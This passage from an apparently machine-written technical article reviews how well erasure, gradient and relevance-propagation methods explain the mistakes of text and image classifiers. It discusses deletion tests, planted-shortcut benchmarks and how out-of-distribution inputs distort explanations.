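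The top entry has the same problem. Deleting "revelatory" leaves a flat film "with a performance by michelle williams", which is a less favorable description. The gold label is "negative", so the deletion makes the correct answer easier, much as deleting "no surprises" did in the textbook example. The network may have given "revelatory" too much weight, but a perfect classifier could also become more confident after the deletion.

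An erasure can score well even when it seems to introduce a new mistake. The most negative score in any of the lists is −0.93, for "effective" in "effective but too-tepid biopic", which has a neutral gold label. That score would correspond to a rise in the probability of "neutral" from 0.10 to 0.85. But most readers would probably call the remaining text, "but too-tepid biopic", negative.

Erasing a word from one of the shortest reviews leaves almost nothing to classify. The review "Brimful." is labelled neutral, and erasing its only word leaves a full stop. The word's score was −0.86 in the plain RNN and −0.69 in the one-directional LSTM. The networks trained on the treebank's phrases as well as its sentences, and the treebank also labels individual tokens, so they had probably learned to classify a full stop as neutral. The improvement is therefore very weak evidence of how they processed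 "brimful".

Asking people to rate the shortened text would separate these cases from real misreadings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, collected such ratings for short phrases by having people score words alone and combined with words like "no", "could" and "quite". The difference between the two scores shows how much a good classifier's output should change when the extra word is removed.

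### Positive words in positive reviews

Some entries don't fit any of the four patterns. "Captivating" appears in the lists for all three networks and scored −0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", which is labeled positive. It isn't obvious why removing praise would help a network classify a positive review correctly.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky don't explain this result, but the most likely explanation is that the network rated the full sentence "very positive" and the deletion lowered the rating to "positive". If "positive" had started with a probability of 0.25, a score of −0.76 would mean that the deletion raised it to 0.72.

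The appendix tables support this inference. In about 19 entries across the three lists, a plainly positive word such as "stunning", "enjoyable" or "clever" scores negatively in a review labelled "positive". Another 19 entries come from reviews labelled "very positive", and the erased word is not plainly positive in any of them. The treebank has 1,852 very positive sentences and 3,111 positive ones, so if the benefit of erasing plainly positive words did not depend on degree, we would expect about 11 entries with such words from the very positive reviews. Overshooting explains their absence, because no class lies above "very positive".

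So the network may have correctly classified "captivating" as praise and got only the strength of the praise wrong. The boundary between degrees of praise depends on where three raters put a slider. The same applies to "mess" in "just a bloody mess", which scored −0.70 in a review labelled "negative", presumably because the network had chosen "very negative".

Some gold labels are wrong. Barnes and colleagues found 452 of the treebank's 2,210 test sentences that all four of their classifiers misclassified, and judged 91 of those 452 labels to be clearly incorrect. If the label is wrong, the words that led the network to the right answer get negative scores. An analyst who looks for the network's worst mistakes will find many mislabelled sentences, because log loss is high when the network confidently predicts the right answer and the label is wrong.

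### Some deletion will almost always help

Even if every label were right and no deletion changed a sentence's meaning, a list like this would contain some words by chance. Suppose deleting an irrelevant word is as likely to lower the log loss as to raise it. In a sentence of 20 such words, the chance that no deletion lowers the loss is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An analyst who tries every word and keeps the best result will nearly always find one whose removal improves the prediction.

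The lists are highly selective. The 2,210 test sentences have roughly 20 words each, which gives about 44,000 deletions, and the bidirectional LSTM's list shows the best 48. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) warn of a "winner's curse", in which choosing features for their large measured effects makes those effects look larger than they are.

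Li, Monroe and Jurafsky don't report a random baseline, such as how often deleting a randomly chosen word helps and by how much, so we can't measure how much of the list is luck. But we can estimate how large random effects would have to be to produce it. Suppose each deletion multiplies the log loss by a random factor whose logarithm follows a bell curve. For chance alone to produce 48 scores of −0.69 or lower, a typical deletion (one standard deviation) would have to cut the log loss by 32 percent or raise it by 47 percent. That seems too large for words like "the" and "of", so luck is unlikely to explain the whole list. The estimate is rough, because extreme values may be more common among real effects than in a bell curve.

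Comparing the lists gives better evidence. Of the 47 entries for the one-directional LSTM, 17 match an entry for the bidirectional LSTM in both word and sentence. If the two lists were independent random draws from 44,000 deletions, we would expect about 0.05 matches. Five entries appear in all three lists: "pleasing", "captivating", "skip", "great" (in "a great deal of sizzle and very little steak") and "slugs" (in "melanie eventually slugs the yankee").

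This agreement rules out accidents in training a single network as the main cause. It doesn't show that the words misled the networks, because a wrong label or a change of meaning would affect all three in the same way. Some entries do look as if they made a list partly by chance. "Revelatory" has the most negative score in the bidirectional LSTM but isn't on either of the other lists, so its score in the one-directional LSTM must be above −0.63 if that list is complete.

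Burns and colleagues offer a more formal solution. They took a BERT classifier of film reviews and had a second BERT model propose replacements for each word. A word counted as important only if swapping it for a replacement changed the classifier's output more than swapping one replacement for another typically did. They set the threshold so that, on average, at most 15 percent of the selected words would be false alarms. About 4 percent of the 95,518 words they tested in 1,000 reviews passed. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the tests are independent, which is not true of words in the same review. In simulations, though, the false alarms almost always stayed within the limit.

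Their test measures how much a word matters to the prediction, but not whether it makes the correct answer more or less likely. It can still be useful for examining mistakes. In one positive review that the classifier called negative, the selected words included "disappointed" and "destroyed". The reviewer had used both about the film's ending before praising the film overall, so this looks like another failure to handle a concession.

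### Vector dimensions that a network can do without

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also erased dimensions of the word vectors and found that their networks relied heavily on dimension 31 of the GloVe vectors. When they retrained the networks without dimension 31, the networks relied heavily on dimension 26 instead. Word frequency accounts for 55 percent of the variation in the size of dimension 31 and 27 percent of the variation in the size of dimension 26.

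After retraining, the networks did almost as well without either dimension. The figures below are percentages correct, except in the last row:

| Task | All 50 dimensions | Without 31 | Without 31 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.2 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Named entities | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.9 |
| Phrase chunking | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| Prefix | 33.4 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Suffix | 20.8 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
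| Sentiment of single words | 85.7 | 81.8 | 86.0 |
| Word shape | 25.6 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| Word frequency (squared error, lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 |

Only the frequency task got clearly worse, with an 18 percent larger error, as we would expect. The dip in word sentiment is probably noise, since it amounts to about 17 of the 446 test words and disappeared when the second dimension was removed as well.

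These results show harm from erasure, so dimension 31 would never appear on a list of erasures that help, even though most of the tasks don't require it. The paper suggests that the networks rely on frequency because it is useful, but can get enough information from other dimensions when it is missing.

Two further comparisons fit this explanation. Vectors from word2vec, another standard method, have no dimension that strongly tracks frequency, presumably because word2vec skips many occurrences of common words during training. Networks trained on these vectors had no single dominant dimension. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, also made networks rely more evenly on the dimensions, but it lowered part-of-speech accuracy with GloVe vectors from 91.2 to 85.7 percent.

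### Searching for words that flip a decision

In the last experiment, the search described earlier, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained a second network to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes a classifier's decision. The second network reads the classifier's internal representation at each word of a review and decides whether to keep or remove that word. The classifier stays fixed. The penalty for scattered removals applies to each switch between keeping and removing within a sentence. Removing two neighbouring words from the middle of a sentence takes two switches, while removing two separate words takes four, so the search favours removing whole phrases.

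They collected about 870,000 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, averaging 120 words, with separate ratings for value, rooms, service and location. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard for a classifier to learn which words belong to which aspect. For each aspect, they therefore kept the 50,000 reviews in which the rating for that aspect differed most from the average of the other ratings.

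The experiments applied the search to a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention to weigh words and sentences. The published results are four example reviews with the removed words marked, and they don't include how often the search succeeded or how many words it usually had to remove. In these examples, the search mostly removed opinions about the relevant aspect. It had to remove more words to change the LSTM's decisions than the memory network's, and sometimes removed passages about other aspects.

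The authors take this as a sign that the memory network is the better classifier. It was more accurate, scoring 38 to 54 percent depending on the aspect, compared with 30 to 51 percent for the LSTM. But an older method that counts single words and word pairs did as well or better on three of the four aspects. The search might also have caused the clumsy deletions, since the second network has to work with the representations the classifier provides.

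The search is rewarded for any change in the rating, so a successful search often doesn't improve the prediction. The LSTM gave the correct rating for rooms in only 29.8 percent of reviews. If the search succeeded on every review and moved each prediction to one of the other four ratings at random, it would turn a correct rating into a wrong one in 30 percent of reviews, replace one wrong rating with another in 53 percent, and correct a mistake in only 18 percent. Real changes wouldn't be random, so these shares are only a rough guide.

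The selection effect is also much stronger here than for single words. A 120-word review has 120 possible single deletions but 2¹²⁰ possible sets of words, and the second network is trained to find any small set that works. Even when removing such a set corrects a mistake, this is weak evidence that those words caused it. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) proposes FRED, a later method that also looks for a minimal set of words, choosing the one whose removal affects the prediction most. FRED explains predictions, so an analyst would still have to compare the result with the gold label to learn whether the words had made the prediction worse.

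## Controlled comparisons of erasure and gradient methods

The word lists would be more convincing next to a baseline. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky don't show what happens when an analyst deletes random words from the same sentences, or words that a gradient method picks out. Leila Arras and several groups of co-authors ran this kind of comparison between 2016 and 2019, using texts that a classifier had got wrong:

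1. Choose a method and score every word in a misclassified text for the true class. A high score should mean that the word supports the true class, and a negative score that it works against it.
2. Delete the lowest-scoring word, then the next lowest, and so on. The scores always come from the full text.
3. After each deletion, run the unchanged classifier again and record the share of texts it now gets right.

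Accuracy starts at zero because the classifier got every text in the test wrong, so even random deletion will correct a few. A method has found misleading words only if accuracy rises faster than it does with random deletion. The same studies ran the reverse test, deleting the highest-scoring words from correctly classified texts to see how fast accuracy falls.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

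Arras and her co-authors most wanted to test layer-wise relevance propagation, which three of the co-authors had helped develop for image classifiers. The method treats the raw score of the target class as relevance and passes it back through the network one layer at a time to the input words.

A unit that adds up its inputs divides its relevance among them in proportion to their contributions. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4 and two inputs that contribute 3 and −1, for a total of 2. The first input receives a relevance of 6 and the second −2, which still add up to 4. The minus sign marks the second input as working against the target class.

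Relevance propagation passes relevance through a squashing function unchanged, which avoids the saturation problem that gradients have. In the earlier example of a classifier that computes 10 × tanh(5x), gradient times input was almost zero at x = 2, whereas relevance propagation assigns the full score of 10 to x.

LSTMs need one more rule because their gates multiply numbers instead of adding them. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, gave all the relevance to the number passing through the gate and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect by setting how much of that number gets through.

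### Squared gradients do worse than chance

The first of these tests used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum posts on twenty topics. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network that applied 800 learned filters to each pair of neighbouring words and kept only each filter's strongest response. The network classified 80.2 percent of test posts correctly. They ran the deletion tests on the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, including posts the network had classified correctly. If the error rate was the same for long posts as for all posts, the network misclassified roughly 1,000 of them.

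They compared relevance propagation with squared gradients, which are closely related to the saliency score that Li, Chen and colleagues used. On correctly classified posts, deleting the words with the largest squared gradients hurt the classifier more than deleting words at random, so squared gradients found words that the classifier needed. On misclassified posts, deleting the words with the smallest squared gradients helped less than deleting words at random. Relevance propagation gave the best results in both tests.

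The 2017 study found the same pattern in film reviews. Arras and colleagues tested the bidirectional LSTM that Li, Chen and colleagues had released, deleting up to five words from each of the 1,849 treebank sentences with at least ten words. These again included correctly classified sentences. On the misclassified sentences, squared gradients were again worse than random.

Squaring a gradient removes its sign, which explains this result and is also a problem for saliency scores. Take a class score of 3a − 3b, with a third input c that has no effect, and let all three inputs equal 1. The squared gradients are 9 for a, 9 for b and 0 for c. Deleting the input with the lowest squared gradient removes c, which leaves the class score unchanged. Deleting an input at random would remove b, the input that works against the class, one time in three. A misleading word has a large effect and therefore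 a large squared gradient, so this method tends to keep the words that the test is meant to find.

The words at each end of the 2017 rankings fit this explanation. When "very positive" was the target class for every test sentence, the ten words with the largest squared gradients included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", and the ten with the smallest included "into", "what" and "a". The ten words with the lowest relevance propagation scores included "forgettable", "shame" and "predictable". "Shame" and "lackadaisical" are near the top of the erasure list for the bidirectional LSTM, so erasure and relevance propagation seem to pick out some of the same words.

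Relevance propagation also gave readable explanations of some mistakes. The network classified "these are names to remember, in order to avoid them in the future" as positive, though its gold label is very negative. With the gold label as the target, "remember" and "future" had negative relevance. The squared gradients did not show this.

### The 2019 comparison

Neither of these studies tested erasure. In 2019 Arras and colleagues added it to the comparison, along with gradient times input and contextual decomposition. Contextual decomposition uses linear approximations of the squashing functions to split an LSTM's internal state into a part that comes from a chosen word and a part that comes from everything else.

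They used the same network and sentences as in 2017, deleted up to three words, and rescaled the results so that random deletion is 0 and erasure measured by probability is 100:

| Method | Misclassified sentences, lowest-scoring words deleted | Correctly classified sentences, highest-scoring words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | −18 | 35 |
| Random deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 31 | 66 |
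| Contextual decomposition | 36 | 92 |
| Relevance propagation | 49 | 97 |
| Erasure, change in the class's raw score | 50 | 96 |
| Erasure, change in the class's probability | 100 | 100 |

The standard deviations in the first column are below 5 points, so relevance propagation and score-based erasure are tied. The score for relevance propagation depends heavily on its rule for gates. Three other versions, which give the gate some of the relevance, scored 11, 3 and −1 on the misclassified sentences.

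Erasure scores 100 partly by definition, because the scale is built around it. The result is also circular, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge. Erasure scores a word by removing it and recording the probability of the true class. The test then removes the same word and checks whether the network now predicts the true class. For the first deletion, erasure therefore chooses the word using nearly the same measurement that the test uses. The test can show how closely a method that needs less computation approximates erasure, but it can't show that erasure is better than the others at finding the words that misled the network.

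Only a small part of the gap between −18 and 100 comes from the linear approximation. Switching from squared gradients to gradient times input, which restores the sign and brings in the size of the input, closes 49 of the 118 points. Erasing the word, while still tracking the raw score, closes another 19. The other 50 come from tracking the probability instead of the raw score, a change unrelated to the use of gradients.

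The last step is so large because the raw score of one class doesn't reflect the scores of the other classes. If a word misleads the network only by raising the score of a wrong class, a method that tracks the gold label's raw score assigns that word zero relevance. This would also explain why relevance propagation and score-based erasure do so much worse on misclassified sentences than on correctly classified ones, where they nearly match probability-based erasure. A gradient of the gold label's log loss would reflect the other classes' scores, so the 31 for gradient times input probably understates how well gradient methods can perform.

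In the book chapter *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, the same authors (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with up to five deletions. Probability-based erasure again did best on the misclassified sentences, followed in order by score-based erasure, relevance propagation, contextual decomposition and gradient times input.

### A subtraction task with a known answer

To escape the circularity, we need a task where we know in advance which inputs matter. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to do arithmetic. The network reads a sequence of numbers, each in one of two channels. It has to add the two numbers in the first channel or, in a second version of the task, subtract the later one from the earlier one. It should ignore the numbers in the second channel.

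If the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.6, the correct answer to the subtraction is 0.2. A good explanation should give the first number a relevance of 0.8, the second −0.6, and all the others zero. The authors trained 50 networks for each version, all of them almost perfectly accurate, and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 numbers. This is the average share of the total relevance, ignoring signs, that each method put on the two numbers that matter:

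| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% |
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Relevance propagation | 99.95% | 99.3% |

Erasure does very poorly on subtraction. Although the networks solved the task, erasure assigned most of the relevance to numbers that had no bearing on the answer. Spreading the relevance evenly over all positions would put about 15 percent on the two correct ones.

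The authors suggest that the network makes errors because its training inputs always contained two relevant numbers, and erasure removes one. This fits another result, that erasure measured the second number's effect badly, with a correlation of −69 percent where −100 would be perfect. It doesn't directly explain why erasure assigns relevance to the numbers that should be ignored, since erasing one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. But erasure replaces a number with zeros in both channels, which never occurred in training either, because every position held a number of at least 0.5. These zeros probably disrupt the network's output wherever they appear. Addition is less sensitive to this, perhaps because the network doesn't have to represent which number came first.

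In error analysis, a blank that disturbs the output can also push it towards the correct answer by accident. An analyst would then see a benefit from erasing a position that the network had rightly ignored. The word-deletion test would count this as a success for erasure, because it scores every method by how the network's output changes when sentences are shortened.

The arithmetic task has its own bias. It favors gradient times input because the correct answer is a linear function of the two numbers and because the gradient is measured on an intact sequence that resembles the training data. Arras and colleagues describe the task as a necessary but not sufficient test. According to the book chapter, relevance propagation gets worse on the task when the LSTM has more memory cells, possibly because the network then uses its gates to store the numbers.

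In another experiment in the same chapter, a simulated agent collects coins, which count only if it has already picked up a moneybag. A simplified LSTM learned to predict the final reward, using the moneybag to open a gate that let it start counting coins. The rule that gives gates no relevance therefore assigned none to the moneybag, even though the reward depended on it. Two of the rules that had done badly on film reviews detected the moneybag. A negation could plausibly work through a gate in the same way, and relevance propagation would then miss a word that erasure would find.

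### Starting from the wrong prediction

All the deletion results so far use the true class as the target. Arras and colleagues recommend the predicted class for explaining single sentences, but they base this on examples of relevance propagation, not on a measurement, and they did not extend the advice to erasure.

A longer version of the newsgroup study, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), does provide a measurement. The researchers took misclassified posts, scored the words for the wrong class that the network had predicted, and deleted the highest-scoring words first, up to 50 per post. Accuracy recovered most when they used relevance propagation to choose the words. This held for three networks whose filters covered one, two or three words at a time. So an analyst can find words that contribute to a mistake by looking for those that support the wrong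 class.

Looking for the words that support a class can also reveal spurious features directly. The same study trained a linear classifier on word counts, which reached 80.1 percent accuracy, almost the same as the convolutional network. The 30 words that most supported the space newsgroup in the linear classifier included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". "Nicho" appears in only nine training posts, all from that group. The convolutional network's top 30 words included no such names and were mostly terms like "orbit" and "spacecraft". In a misclassified post, a name like "nicho" would have a high score for the wrong class but might not affect the raw score of the right one.

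### Planted shortcuts in text

An analyst can't determine from a deletion test whether a network learned a shortcut. Researchers compare methods for detecting shortcuts by planting one in the training data, confirming that the network uses it, and checking which methods identify it.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added 20 percent more training examples, each containing made-up tokens that determined its label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the second, a token counted only if another was also present, and in the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

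They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcuts. On test texts whose labels followed the planted tokens, the trained networks got at least 99.7 percent right, while networks trained on the original data got 50 percent, which is chance. An explanation method passes if it ranks the planted tokens above all the real words. The figures below are the share of top-ranked tokens that were part of the shortcut, as a range over the datasets:

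| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient, unsigned | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

Bastings and colleagues did not test single-word erasure. The most similar method in their table is LIME, which hides many random sets of words, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to estimate each word's contribution. LIME worked best when it replaced hidden words with the token for unknown words, and on average it did worse when it deleted them. They think this is because the networks had been trained with the unknown-word token. This agrees with the subtraction task, where a kind of blank absent from the network's training spoiled the results.

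The unsigned gradient was the best method for BERT here, though squared gradients were the worst in the word-deletion test. These results are compatible because a planted shortcut has a very large effect and so appears at the top of a ranking by size, while the deletion test on misclassified texts starts with the lowest-ranked words.

The poor results of gradient times input on BERT are a bigger problem, because the method is the natural signed substitute for erasure. It did well on LSTMs, at least for simple shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let information skip past layers, make its gradients less noisy, but this would explain only why the unsigned gradient does better on BERT. For a transformer such as BERT, an analyst might do better to shortlist words by gradient size and then erase each one to see whether the gold label becomes more or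 less likely.

The study also included test texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, as it would in a real mistake, and the results were very similar. However, the figures come from one training run per network, and the planted tokens predicted the label much more reliably than most real shortcuts do. The methods can disagree completely on a real review. In one BERT example, the unsigned gradient ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, while gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest score in the sentence.

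### Planted shortcuts in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the analyst, unlike Bastings and colleagues, doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

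Four gradient-based methods produced heatmaps of the important pixels. When a network relied on the tag and the image contained it, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for bone age. None of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blur.

The heatmaps also highlighted the tag in networks that didn't rely on it. With dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that didn't. A tag is a sharp, unusual object, and a gradient can be large there whether or not the network uses it. An analyst who already suspected the tag would have taken the second network's heatmap as confirmation.

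If the analyst had only images without the tag, the heatmaps gave no clear warning. Adebayo and colleagues also showed 200 people either one type of explanation or none, and asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When the participants didn't know about possible shortcuts, no type of explanation led them to clearly reject the faulty networks. When they did know, only one method worked, and it requires the user to name the suspected concept in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this.

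Adebayo and colleagues did not test erasure as an explanation method, but they used the reverse of it to confirm that a network relied on the tag. They added the tag to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They counted a network as relying on the tag if the prediction switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time. Erasing the tag should therefore have given few of the false alarms that the heatmaps did. But this works only for someone who already suspects the tag, and covering one small patch can't erase a blurred background.

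### Comparisons on transformers

The LSTM results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from a network that misclassified more than half of its test sentences, and the BERT results show that a ranking of methods on LSTMs may not hold for transformers.

Planted shortcuts have since become more realistic. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, objected that earlier studies had tested only extreme cases. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in just 0.3 percent of the training reviews. They then inserted each name into test reviews in place of the original actor and measured the percentage classified correctly:

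| Reviews | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

Replacing the "good" actor with the original one raises accuracy on negative reviews by 36 points and lowers it on positive reviews by 13. A shortcut should produce this pattern, because removing it helps where it contradicts the gold label and hurts where it agrees. A misread word like "bonehead" can also help in one review and hurt in another. But swapping actors doesn't change the critic's opinion, so the gold label still applies, and the improvement can't come from making the review easier to classify.

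Much weaker shortcuts than this can still reduce accuracy. When each name appeared in only 0.1 percent of the training reviews, and 20 percent of those reviews had the opposite label, accuracy on reviews that contradicted the shortcut fell by 4 points.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) later tested versions of relevance propagation and two gradient methods on the newer models BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They used grammar to determine the right answer. A verb must agree with its subject, so an explanation of why the model prefers "is" to "are" should point to the subject. They left out erasure, which earlier studies had found worse than ALTI-Logit, one of the methods they did test.

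Their choice of target would also suit error analysis. They explain the difference between the raw scores of the two verb forms rather than the score of one form. For a misclassified example, the target would be the gold label's score minus the wrong prediction's score. This would help identify words that mislead a network by raising the wrong class's score.

Text generation makes this harder. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, calls attribution for large language models "largely an open problem". The same prompt can produce different outputs, gradients take a lot of computation in very large models, and it isn't clear whether to score tokens, phrases or whole documents.

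*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the first difficulty by fixing one response to each prompt and scoring how much each prompt token supports it. It compares its own method with erasure, gradient times input, LIME and others on six language models and seven prompts. One test deletes the highest-ranked tokens and measures how quickly the response becomes less likely, which gives erasure the same built-in advantage it had in 2019. The test uses the model's own response, whether or not it is correct, so a high score means that a method finds the tokens behind an answer, right or wrong, but not that it can tell which answers are wrong.

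## Whether a model's output on an erased input can be trusted

Erasing a word may change a network's output just because the remaining text is odd, but erasure relies on the assumption that the output changes only because the word's information is missing. For example, deleting "lacks" from one review on the bidirectional LSTM's list leaves "what it in originality it makes up for in intelligence". The network had probably seen few sentences like that in training, and an input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution.

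Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) raised this objection for language in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally lengthens short texts to a standard length, lowers the probability to 0.890. The comma has almost no bearing on whether the critic enjoyed the film, so Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the odd input.

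*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the extreme case of a classifier that calls every ungrammatical text negative. Most deletions from "It's a masterpiece" break the sentence and turn the prediction negative, so most of its words look important. In a correctly classified negative review, no word looks important. The effect on error analysis would be worse, because if the classifier mistook a negative review for a positive one, almost any deletion that made the text ungrammatical would correct the mistake, and nearly every word would look misleading.

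Deleting a word can produce a large benefit without breaking the grammar, though. Of the ten strongest entries for the bidirectional LSTM, five deletions ("lacks", "shame", "by-the-books", "misses" and "enjoying") leave an ungrammatical sentence. The other five, including "bonehead", leave more or less ordinary English, and their scores are in the same range.

### How a less confident network can look like a better one

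An odd input doesn't have to favor the gold label to produce a benefit. It only has to make the network less sure of a wrong answer:

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive (gold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| One word erased | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The gold label's log loss falls from 3.91 to 1.61, a score of −0.59, even though the network's output no longer reflects the review's meaning. The erased word may not have contributed to the mistake.

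Flattening of this kind could explain some of the published entries. The weakest score on the bidirectional LSTM's list is −0.69. Complete flattening would produce that score only if the gold label started with a probability below 0.006. But partial flattening can raise the gold label's probability to almost 0.50 if that label is the runner-up and the other three classes have negligible probability. In that case, a starting probability of 0.10 is low enough to produce the score.

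Flattening that shrinks the gaps between all the raw scores by the same factor keeps their order, so it can't lift the gold label above the wrong class. If an erasure turns a wrong answer into the right one, it must have done more than flatten the scores in this way. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky don't print the predicted classes, so we can't check their lists for such corrections.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, study a broader version of this problem. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70 percent are correct. They found that common classifiers for images and tables of data were badly calibrated on erased inputs. They also prove a result about log loss which implies that, on average over many examples,

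change in log loss = information lost + increase in calibration error

Information here is how much the network's output reveals about the correct label, and calibration error is how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies. An erasure can therefore lower the average log loss in two ways. It may make the output a better guide to the label, as we would expect if the erased part had pushed the network toward wrong labels. Or, if the network was overconfident, it may bring the probabilities closer to the true frequencies without helping the network tell the classes apart.

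Their remedy is to divide the network's raw scores by a number, called a temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. They use labeled examples to fit a separate temperature for each range of the share of the input erased. This made explanations more stable and better at finding features that matter for accuracy. It would probably help less when a single word is erased. One word is 5 percent of a 20-word sentence, so the full and erased sentences could easily fall in the same range and get the same temperature. A shared temperature would reduce general overconfidence but would not correct flattening caused by the gap where the word was.

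### Confident predictions from one or two words

Networks don't always become less confident on odd inputs. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed as many words as they could without changing a network's answer, a procedure they call input reduction:

1. Estimate each word's importance, meaning how much the probability of the predicted answer would fall without it. They used gradient times input for this.
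2. Remove the least important word and run the network again.
3. Repeat until the next removal would change the answer.

To find even shorter texts, they also explored several removals at each step instead of only one. They applied this to questions about a paragraph, questions about an image, and the second sentence of natural language inference pairs, leaving the paragraph, image or first sentence intact. They then gave people 200 examples per task that the network had classified correctly:

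| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, full text (%) | Human accuracy, reduced text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph (F1, which gives credit for partial overlap) | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about an image | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Inference, "entailment" | 1.5 for all inference pairs | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Inference, "neutral" | | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Inference, "contradiction" | | 76.2 | 60.6 |

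The networks still gave the right answer for all these reduced texts, because the procedure doesn't allow the answer to change. Their confidence fell slightly on the paragraph and inference tasks and rose on the image task. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and the network's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Treated as a single large erasure, this reduction would score −0.62.

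Erasing one word from a second question also shows the problem. The passage says where two football teams practiced, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removed "Broncos" first, which makes the question unanswerable. Yet the network's probability for the correct start of the answer rose from 0.90 to 0.92, so by that measure erasing the word helped slightly. The probability for the correct end fell only from 0.89 to 0.88.

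Feng and colleagues blame the network for this. They treat the low importance of "Broncos" as an accurate finding that the network ignores the word, and I think they are right.

 The mistake would be to conclude that "Broncos" had misled it.

Fine-tuning the networks to spread their probabilities evenly over the answers when given a reduced text lessened the problem. Accuracy on normal texts hardly changed, and the average number of words left after reduction rose to 5.0 for questions about paragraphs, 2.9 for questions about images and 2.2 for inference. This fine-tuning could hinder error analysis, because it trains networks to flatten their output on damaged texts, which is how false benefits arise. The effect on single deletions may be small, since the fine-tuning used only very short remnants.

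Image classifiers behave in a similar way. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept only the 5 percent of pixels that best supported each prediction and set the rest to zero. Three networks were on average 1 to 4 percentage points more confident on these remnants than on the full images. New networks trained only on the remnants were nearly as accurate on test images as networks trained on full ones. Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels, which look meaningless to people, contain real statistical patterns. High confidence on a strange input therefore doesn't prove that the output is arbitrary.

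### Blanks that favor one class

A blank can also push predictions towards a particular class. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs and found that a standard image network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". They call this missingness bias. Because of it, LIME explanations made with different blank colors agreed little more than random explanations did.

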